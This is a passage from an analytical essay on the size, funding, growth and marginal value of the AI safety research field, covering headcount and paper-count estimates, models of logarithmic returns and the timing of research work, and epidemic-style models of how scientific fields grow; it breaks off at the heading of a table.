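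As an example with invented figures, suppose 80% of the work is on capabilities and 5% of that also helps present-day safety, which makes 4%. Direct safety work adds another 2%, for a total of 6%. If a tenth of this carries over to advanced AI, the relevant share is 0.6%, or about 500 of the 84,000 academics. Leech assumed that such work is 80% less effective than research aimed at the problem, so those 500 would count as 100 dedicated researchers. The lists of insiders at the time also came to roughly a hundred active people, so a relevant share as small as 0.6% would be enough to match the whole community.

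Leech concluded that academics probably contributed about as much as insiders or more, though his uncertainty was vast. The post named nine academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they act. One commenter objected that these nine took two decades, while insiders had produced two results in 2019 alone that Leech rated above them. This commenter thought insiders did about 70% of the valuable work, because alignment needs focused attention and people pursuing other goals rarely solve its central problems. Another pointed out that a huge number of academics study animals, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

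The answer depends on the discount, which nobody has measured. If work on neighbouring problems is 98% less effective rather than 80%, academics would need a relevant share of about 6% to match a hundred insiders. Leech did not think the estimate made AI safety a low priority, since the field was still tiny compared with capability research. But if the estimate is even partly right, insiders who counted only one another overestimated how much of the field's work each newcomer would add.

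### Few funders, few cities

Universities and government agencies showed little interest in alignment, so the field came to depend on a few donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The danger of depending on so few donors became clear in 2022. As Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

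Most of the people involved live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, their funders and employees of the AI companies they are supposed to scrutinise may be friends, housemates or couples. This makes work quicker: Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that it is much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger. It also lets a few people influence a lot of research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames the views of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and of grant-makers associated with them. Other interpretability researchers would dispute that, but if he is right, having more independent funders would make the field less vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

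### The gap between safety and ethics

The founders' interest in future systems also set them apart from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Some engineers answer that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 letter to *Science*, Lazar and Nelson noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

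Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. Too many unrelated papers remained, so they had a language model judge whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. About 45% of these used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and the rest used both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

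In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors, compared with about half if authors had paired up without regard to field. The separation is considerable, but it is unclear how the percentage accounts for authors who had used both vocabularies, who made up 51% of the network. The published figures are consistent only if every link lies within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one field. If they left the links out, the 83.1% excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

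Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The connection looks fragile, since the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. Most of this concentration, though, arises because a few authors write with very many others, and it would appear however one divided the network. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Well-connected authors do seem to link the two fields disproportionately often, since removing the top 400 raised the share of links that stay within one field to 90.7%.

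Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller expected from shuffled labels. The chains connected 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% within ethics. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from safety than from ethics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the two fields are closed camps.

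Such a network shows only who writes together, although ideas can also travel between fields when people read, cite or argue with one another. This one also leaves out journals, preprints, company reports and the forums, where the founders' successors publish much of their work. Its safety terms include "testing" and "explainability", which many engineers use without having heard of SL4. The gap in collaboration is real, but specialists in most sciences probably write mainly with one another, so the founders may not have caused much of it.

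AI safety and AI ethics overlap more in their subjects than in their authors. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, they found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. But ethics researchers ask whether someone affected by an automated decision gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers want to understand how a model works so that they can monitor and control it. The titles and abstracts have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. Part of that change may only be in style, since researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.

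## How big is the field and how fast is it growing?

Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Roughly 600 did technical work, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. In 2022 McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, so the total nearly tripled in three years.

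Both estimates are rough. The Effective Altruism Forum post that argued for growth in 2022 estimated that about 150 people worked on technical AI safety, half of McAleese's figure for the same year.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and got more data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a mentoring programme. He then used each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research to estimate its full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs), and he calls each estimate an intuitive guess. His technical list has about 70 entries, ranging from lone researchers to the UK's AI Security Institute, which he put at 50 FTEs. His estimates for the organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 technical FTEs.

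To estimate growth he also needed totals for earlier years, and here he made a strong assumption, that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For each year from 2010 he added up the staff of the organisations that existed then, and fitted an exponential curve to the totals:

staff in year t = staff in 2010 × (1 + g)^(t − 2010)

In the best-fitting curve, the number of staff grows 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. The same method gave 24% annual growth for the number of organisations.

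Under that assumption, the 21% reflects how often people founded organisations and how big those organisations are now. It leaves out hiring by organisations that already existed. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. Its safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, but this growth doesn't affect the curve. The list implies 56 technical FTEs in 2015, whereas one person who was around at the time remembers at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI. The total then rises to 108 in 2016 because five more groups are added at their present size. McAleese agrees that the early figures are too high. Inflated early figures flatten the curve, so the true growth rate was probably above 21%. His 2022 model, in which each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, gave 28%.

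The growth rate for non-technical staff is harder to interpret because McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year but also found that a straight line fits the totals well. Linear growth means adding the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling, and 30% can only be an average.

His earlier model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 604, a quarter more. (He first published 620, but a reader noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people, so he replaced the two entries with one of 30.) The field may have grown faster than he expected, but he had also added organisations to the list, and some of the extra people were probably already in the field in 2022. Another reader observed that he always revises past years upwards, and estimated that the 2025 figure might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That factor is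 probably too high, because some of the revisions come from the new assumption about past staff, which doesn't affect how many people he missed in 2025.

### People left out and people wrongly included

McAleese accepts that he used the number of people at organisations known for AI safety as a proxy for the size of the field. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this misses many academics who work on safety, some of them full-time, without calling themselves safety researchers. The researcher's own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including a Beijing institute with "safety" and "superalignment" in its web address. The count also leaves out people who divide their time between safety and other AI research.

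The non-technical total of about 500, by contrast, overstates the number of people doing research. The published table has 489 people, but only about 160 of them work at organisations that McAleese labels as research. About 80 work at advocacy groups, and 50 at the European Union's AI Office. Some organisations under other labels also do research, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, so 160 is too low a count of policy researchers.

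The rise from 100 to 500 may also be overstated. Nearly 300 of the 489 people work at organisations that already existed in 2022, so either those organisations grew a great deal or he counted them more generously the second time. He seems to have counted more generously at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which he put at 5 people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of highly advanced AI, which would mean about 6 people and almost no growth.

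### Government and company teams in 2026

Newer figures suggest the technical count is well out of date. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, says in its 2025–26 annual report that the AI Security Institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, twice the number McAleese listed. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

The only count of safety staff at the companies comes from a journalist. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

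McAleese counted only 85 technical staff at the first three companies and did not list xAI. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. He put OpenAI at 15, and it is hard to believe that the company hired 185 more safety researchers in half a year. He counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, while Olson, as Mentat notes, left "safety" undefined, so it could include people who moderate harmful content or write policy. If Olson's figure and the institute's new one were nevertheless added to McAleese's list in place of his own, the technical total would rise from 604 to about 940.

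Company teams are also becoming harder to count. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two leaders of Google DeepMind's main team for existential risk, explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team used to do much of the company's work on severe risks from its most advanced models, but many teams across Google now share that work. A count based on safety teams' web pages would miss the safety work of an engineer who spends a month building a safety monitor into a product.

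### Counting papers instead

In 2026 another group avoided the problem of job titles by counting papers. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model labeled each paper as AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and truthfulness, or general capabilities. It labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, and interpretability was the largest topic among them.

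| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, from nine to 999, and their share rose about 25-fold. Both multiples are unreliable because the 2019 count is so small. If the model wrongly labelled three in every thousand ordinary papers as safety papers, about eight of the nine papers found for 2019 would be false positives, compared with about 33 of the 999 for 2026. The recent figures are much more reliable, and they show the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024, when the share went from 1.5% to 4.2%.

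A model that sees only a title and an abstract has to rely on how researchers describe their work. Its makers published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, and they acknowledge that safety has no sharp boundary with neighbouring topics such as hallucination or fairness. A more serious problem is that researchers' descriptions may have changed over time. Someone who tested image classifiers against doctored pictures in 2019 might run similar tests on chatbots today and present them as safety research. The count would then rise faster than the amount of safety research. The conference data also omit workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. The figures are therefore better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the whole field.

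### Why papers grew faster than staff

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's head count for technical AI safety doubled, while safety papers at the three conferences increased more than fifteenfold. Part of the gap comes from the growth of the conferences themselves, which accepted about 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The share of accepted papers that were about safety also rose about 6.3-fold, which accounts for the rest of the increase in safety papers.

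Most of the additional papers came from people McAleese did not try to count. The group behind the paper count searched the text of each safety paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, about 85% of the total increase. The group estimates that it missed around a tenth of the links to organisations, which would barely change the result. They would also count papers from an organisation missing from their list as outside work. On the other hand, their test for a link was lenient, since they counted a paper as linked even if its authors only thanked a funder.

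Outsiders explain only part of the gap. Linked papers increased thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, while McAleese's list implies that technical staff grew only about 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025. Five papers is a very small base, but safety researchers may also have started to send more of their work to conferences, as critics of the forums had urged. Many of them also help with other people's papers, so a small number of experienced people can contribute to a large number of papers. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42, and Shah and Farquhar report that their team advised more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years.

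If most of the growth comes from outside safety organisations, it is misleading to picture about a thousand people working alone on the problem. A newcomer to a safety organisation would be joining a much larger body of researchers, most of whom were not recruited or trained by any safety programme. The group that counted the papers concluded that the field's supporters should now put more effort into improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, and not only into increasing the number of researchers and papers. But their data do not show how relevant the outside work is, so the case for that advice is incomplete.

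### Compared with capability research

Safety researchers are a small minority in AI. Leech used an estimate that at least 84,000 academics worked on AI in 2020, and the 600 technical FTEs equal less than 1% of that number. Olson's figure of 3.4% for the four companies is less useful because it counts all employees, many of whom do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's. Openings may not reflect current staff, but if 30% of the 11,000 employees worked in such roles, safety staff would make up nearly 5% of the rest.

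Published research is also a poor guide to how companies divide their effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that Finke had not included a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another raised the more basic problem that companies often publish safety work but keep private most of their research on making their best language models more capable. A company could then seem to care more about safety only because it had become more secretive about everything else. The same bias could affect the 8.3% figure for conference papers to a lesser degree, since companies also submit papers to conferences.

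Safety has probably become a larger part of openly published machine learning research, but its share of the work inside the leading companies is unknown, so it is unclear whether safety is catching up overall. At the conferences, the number of safety papers has clearly grown faster than the number of other papers. One reader of McAleese's analysis thought that capability research was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than McAleese's estimate of 21% for safety staff, because the number of machine learning papers doubles about every two years and OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. But the 21% is probably too low, and OpenAI's 3,000 employees include salespeople.

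### Size and progress

McAleese compared the field with other scientific efforts, using rough figures from ChatGPT. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Apollo programme about 400,000 workers, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. He took the projects with a few thousand people as a sign that a field of that size can make progress on a major technical problem. They do show that this is possible, but with efforts ranging from one person to 400,000, it is hard to judge from a head count how close a field is to its goal.

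Counting papers does not show whether the research makes a dangerous outcome less likely, because reviewers can accept a paper as new and sound without asking that question. The group that classified the conference papers considered scoring each one for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were poor at judging this and that people sometimes disagreed with one another.

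## Why might one more researcher matter more in a young field?

AI safety lacks a good measure of progress, so people who want the field to grow often rely on an argument that applies to any field. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so someone who joins while a field is small has a better choice of problems than someone who joins later. In 2014 and 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, modelled this idea mathematically. He concluded that research usually has roughly logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress.

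### One problem of unknown difficulty

The model starts with a problem that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it doesn't fit the model because people can roughly estimate its cost.

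He assumed that each such problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Researchers solve the problem completely once the total resources ever spent on it reach D, and they get nothing before that. Nobody knows D in advance, and the model applies only if people are unsure enough about it. As a rough test, he suggested that they should see no more than a 30% chance that D falls in any particular tenfold range.

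Someone that unsure should find D about as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that researchers have solved the problem by the time they have spent z is

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the problem could take anything from 100 to a million researcher-years. There are four tenfold steps between those limits, so each step brings a 25% chance of success, and each doubling brings about 7.5%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is as good as going from 100,000 to 200,000. But the second doubling takes a hundred times as much work, so each researcher-year in it contributes a hundredth as much. In general, one more researcher-year adds

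1 / (z × ln(y/x))

to the chance of success, which falls in proportion to the work already done.

Researchers also learn from failure. If they have spent z researcher-years without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, D must be larger than z. The chance of success from one more researcher-year then becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, that is about 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 fruitless researcher-years and 1 in 230,000 after 100,000, so the later researcher now contributes 33 times less instead of 100 times less. Cotton-Barratt also considered a distribution with no upper limit on the difficulty, and there too the value of extra work was inversely proportional to z.

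### From one problem to a field

A field has many problems, and researchers can make progress without solving all of them. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that the total benefit B from a field rises with the logarithm of the total resources R:

B = k ln R + c

Here k measures how productive the field is and c is a constant. The slope of ln R is 1/R, so the marginal return (the benefit of one more unit of resources) is k/R.

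A young field might have ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten years each and ten that take about a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest would finish the first ten after 10 researcher-years, the next ten after 110 and the last ten after 1,110. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before but brings the same benefit, assuming that solving a hard problem is worth the same on average as solving an easy one. Luck averages out over many problems, so the logarithm describes actual progress here and not only the chance of success, as it did with one problem.

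Researchers do not know which problems are easiest. But in a companion piece on the theory, Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same pattern of diminishing returns whether researchers pick the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources required or know nothing and divide their effort equally among all of them. Equal division makes returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his simulations of equal division, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal return by 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the figure was 1.9. He suspected that this difference came from the simulation's fixed list of problems, because in real fields the list usually grows as people work on it.

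He assumes that the hardest problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. These assumptions may not hold in AI safety. People who think alignment has one central problem, and that everything else is peripheral, should reject both and go back to the single-problem model, in which there may be no visible progress until the end.

Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 by noticing that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially. Effective altruists made it part of a standard formula for comparing causes. *Concave and convex altruism* (2022) explains that the formula multiplies the scale of a problem by how easily people can make progress on it and by its "neglectedness", defined as 1/R, where R is the resources devoted to the problem. The post adds that the formula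 depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, though it is so neat that it can look true by definition.

Using the law requires an estimate of k. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research. If spending on it rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% rise in spending adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety researchers have no agreed measure of progress comparable to healthy life expectancy, so they can use the model to compare one newcomer with another but not to calculate how much either will achieve.

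### What growth adds

If R is the number of researchers, one person who joins a field of 300 adds k/300, twice as much as one who joins a field of 600. But doubling the field adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether it grows from 300 to 600 or from 600 to 1,200.

Strictly, R is all the work that people have ever put into the field. Head counts can stand in for it while a field grows at a steady rate, because the accumulated work then stays at a fixed multiple of the current year's. If the number of researchers rises by 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical staff, that multiple is just under six. R also grows by 21% a year, and yearly progress is

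k ln(1.21R) − k ln R = k ln 1.21 ≈ 0.19k

R no longer appears in the equation, so progress is the same every year. At this growth rate, a field of 600 people would have about 4,000 after ten years, but the 4,000 would achieve no more in a year than the 600 did. A newcomer can therefore be very valuable in a field whose progress never speeds up.

It would still be a mistake to stop recruiting. If the field stayed at 600 researchers for ten years, it would make about 1.0k of progress, compared with 1.9k if it kept growing. Growth would nearly double the total for the decade, even though annual progress would not increase from one year to the next.

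*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) applies this model to head counts. It assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk from AI by 20 percentage points, and finds that one more career in a field of 350 people lowers it by 49 in a million. With the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025, the same formula gives about 16 in a million. Counting outside authors of safety papers as well would lower the estimate further. Because the 20 percentage points are an assumption, how the estimate changes with the size of the field is more informative than either result.

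Dividing the whole field's achievement by the number of people in it can overstate a newcomer's value, as a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* pointed out. In the model with 350 people, the average member lowers the risk by about 290 in a million, six times as much as the next person to join would.

Advocates of joining early seldom mention that, in this model, the lead gained from extra work shrinks as the field grows. If nobody solves an easy problem this year, somebody will probably solve it later, so Cotton-Barratt measures the value of extra work by how far ahead it puts the field at each later date. A field of 300 people that has always grown by 21% a year has accumulated about 1,700 researcher-years, and one extra researcher-year puts it ahead by k/1,700. Ten years later the total is about 11,600 and the lead is only k/11,600, the same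 as if someone had added the researcher-year just before that date.

So if people knew when they would need the solution, the logarithm alone would give them no reason to prefer early work to late work. Early work is more valuable if its results are useful in the meantime, if it attracts more people, or if the deadline might come soon.

### Square-root returns in very young fields

Cotton-Barratt expected the law to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower. For the beginning, he cited Roland Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), which used publication data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics to compare the number of people in each science with the number of first-rate contributors. In both sciences, the number of first-rate contributors followed the logarithm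 of the total number of people, except in the early phases, when the square root seemed to fit better.

With square-root returns, B = k√R + c, and the marginal return is k/(2√R). The two laws have quite different consequences:

| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extra progress from one more unit of resources | k/R | k/(2√R) |
| Value of a newcomer at 300 people, compared with one at 600 | 2 times | 1.41 times |
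| Yearly progress if resources grow 21% a year | Constant | Rises 10% a year |

The last figure comes from the square root of 1.21, which is 1.1. If R grows by 21% a year, √R and the progress made each year both grow by 10%, so annual progress would double in a little over seven years. The case for expanding the field is therefore stronger under square-root returns than under logarithmic returns, although early newcomers have a smaller advantage over later ones.

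AI safety may not follow the square-root pattern. Nobody has a rule for when a field stops being young, and a science can gain eminent members without getting much closer to its goals. Wagner-Döbler also found that the relation between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated a great deal, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. The shape of the curve evidently depends on what one counts as progress, since returns were constant or even increasing when he counted new mathematical formulas, theorems and axioms instead of people.

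### When work is worth most

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. His main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", the difficulty of foreseeing distant threats clearly. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

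Other kinds of work are better done early. One is what Ord called course setting, because a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if somebody notices soon. People and organisations that improve their skills early have longer to use them. Growth can compound, and Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting at the start might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that one stage has to be finished before the next can begin. Ord was least certain about this reason, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

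Surveys at the time suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more direct research in the decades after. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or make the subject respectable among academics. One commenter thought he still undervalued direct research as a way to recruit, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

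Ord also warned against growing as fast as possible. Rapid growth may lower the average quality of a movement's work, change its core values as newcomers join, or make it more likely to collapse. He said these dangers had to be balanced against the benefits of growing sooner, but he did not estimate how large the dangers were. If they are large, the estimate of a hundredfold return on recruiting could be much too high, since the return depends on who the recruits are and whether they stay.

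Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that Ord's advice underrated the chance of an early deadline. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes soon, only the people already in the field can help, so each of them accounts for a larger share of the work. He compared the value of research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with research aimed at the following 50 ("later"):

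value of soon work / value of later work = (pS/pL) × (nS/nL) × (rL/rS)

The first ratio compares how likely the two scenarios are. The second compares how relevant today's work is to each, which allows for nearsightedness. The third compares the total work people will have done before they need a solution, which matters because returns are logarithmic. Using median guesses from a handful of FHI researchers, he got 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work aimed at the less likely scenario was worth about three times as much as work aimed at the more likely one.

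He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts further work and the field grows exponentially until the deadline. A 1% head start then stays at 1%, and work aimed at the later scenario came out about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results. The guesses behind these results varied widely (the five for the third ratio ran from 1.4 to 30), so a different researcher's numbers could reverse the conclusion. Still, a newcomer who does good research and also attracts others has an advantage under both assumptions.

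Ord has since moved somewhat towards this view. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He now argues that AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, which gives an "extra multiplier" to direct work done now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. But he still favours founding fields and training students, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. In 2014 he set aside a decade for growth, which is now over, so even his original schedule would now put more weight on research.

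### Where the logarithm may mislead

The logarithm is a way to express ignorance about a problem, so people should move away from it as they learn more. Cotton-Barratt accepts that an extra $100 spent on fusion today has practically no chance of solving it today, whatever the formula gives, but replies that the extra work matters mainly because it changes the chance of success later. The model also assumes that a solution exists. Someone who puts the chance of that at 50% should halve the estimated value of every newcomer, early or late, and should lower the 50% as researchers keep failing. The argument for joining a young field still holds as a starting guess about an unfamiliar problem, but it is not a finding about AI safety.

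Problems that require a minimum effort are a stronger objection to the claim. When COVID-19 emerged, spending $2 million on a vaccine instead of $1 million would have given no appreciable chance of ending the pandemic, because nobody can supply billions of people with a vaccine for that money, though going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Yet by the usual formula, the first few million dollars should have been extraordinarily valuable, because nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Early spending might have been useful by encouraging more, but much more was obviously coming anyway.

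When work on a problem has little effect until it passes a threshold, progress follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. *Concave and convex altruism* calls the first part a "valley of zero marginal impact" that people have to cross before they make any difference. A newcomer's value then depends on whether enough others will join, and it makes more sense for people to agree on one project than for each to look for the most neglected one. If everyone knew where the threshold was and that the field would reach it, each researcher-year would bring the solution closer by the same amount, and the early ones would have no special value.

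Starting a field is also hard for more ordinary reasons. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first people to take up a problem have no earlier work to build on and no mentors, and may have to start an organisation staffed entirely by beginners. The Singularity Institute's first years fit this description rather well. AI safety has since overcome many of these difficulties, so a newcomer in 2026 can find mentors, employers and a literature, which someone in 2001 could not.

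Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use an S-shaped curve to model a funder with about $4 billion who wants highly capable AI to turn out well. The funder can save money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. In this model, increasing the budget from $4 million to $40 million adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of success. The next two tenfold increases add 5 and 23 points, and the last, from $4 billion to $40 billion, adds 35. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase would add the same amount.

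Each step also costs ten times as much as the one before, so a dollar still does more good in a small budget than in a large one. But the advantage is much smaller than it would be with logarithmic returns. The average return per dollar falls about sixfold between the first step and the third, instead of a hundredfold. The inputs are guesses, and the funder can save money until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve, which individual researchers cannot easily do with their working years. Even so, the calculation suggests that a threshold can weaken the case for early work without reversing it.

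How far this applies to AI safety depends on whether partial results help. A better test for dangerous capabilities, or a monitor that catches some misbehaving agents, is useful even if nobody finds a complete solution. Anyone who thinks that only a complete solution will protect people from a superintelligent system should expect the threshold number of researchers to be high. The 2022 forum post that asked for tens of thousands of researchers comes close to this view, on which the 151st researcher mattered mainly by bringing the field closer to that number.

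Early researchers may also work on the wrong problem, as Ord's point about nearsightedness implies. Someone who joins a field of 300 people has twice the marginal return of someone who joins at 600, but that advantage disappears if the earlier work is half as likely to be relevant. If early work is worth only a tenth as much, as Ord suggested it could be, joining early is better only when compared with joining after the field has become more than ten times larger. The Singularity Institute's abandoned programming language helped nobody build a safe system, even though few people were working on the problem at the time.

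In Cook and Corlouer's model, the stock of research, R, loses value as the methods used to build AI change. If much of what safety researchers did before large language models no longer applies, R is smaller than the field's history suggests, and the next person to join will find more easy problems left.

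## What happened when other research fields grew?

Many sciences have already grown from a few dozen people to thousands, so their records offer some check on the logarithmic returns described in the previous section. The check is indirect because researchers can count a field's authors, papers and citations, but not how much closer it came to its goals.

### Six fields that spread like epidemics

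In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) treated the spread of a new scientific idea like the spread of a disease. They collected the papers on six subjects from large publication databases: cosmological inflation and cosmic strings (rival theories about the early universe), prions (the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

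They then adapted a model that epidemiologists use for diseases with an incubation period. Susceptible researchers (S) might take up the idea, exposed ones (E) are still learning it, infectious ones (I) publish on it and can teach it, and recovered ones have moved on to other work. If N is the total of all four groups, the yearly flows between them are roughly

from susceptible to exposed: β × S × I / N

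from exposed to infectious: κ × E

from infectious to recovered: γ × I

Here β measures how effectively contact spreads the idea, 1/κ is the average length of an apprenticeship, and 1/γ is the average time people keep publishing on the subject. New susceptible people also arrive each year. The model closely matched the growth in the number of authors in all six fields, though a model with this many adjustable parameters can fit many different curves.

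The average apprenticeship ranged from 1.4 years for bird flu to 5 years for inflation, about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral job. Bettencourt and colleagues inferred these times from the growth curves rather than by following individual careers. If the same range holds for AI safety, people who take up the subject at the end of 2026 will on average start publishing on it between the spring of 2028 and the end of 2031. However, some people learn the relevant skills in another field first. The best fit for carbon nanotubes starts with about 500 people already in the exposed group, because many scientists had been working on similar forms of carbon and were more or less ready to contribute. Machine learning researchers who move into the experimental parts of AI safety may be in a similar position.

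Bettencourt and colleagues also compared each year's new papers with the number of authors who entered the field that year. In all six fields they found the same simple relation:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant that differs from field to field. If α is 1, then when the number of newcomers doubles, so does the number of papers. If α is above 1, the number of papers per newcomer rises as more people join, and if α is below 1, it falls.

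| Field | α | Papers when new authors double | Average apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
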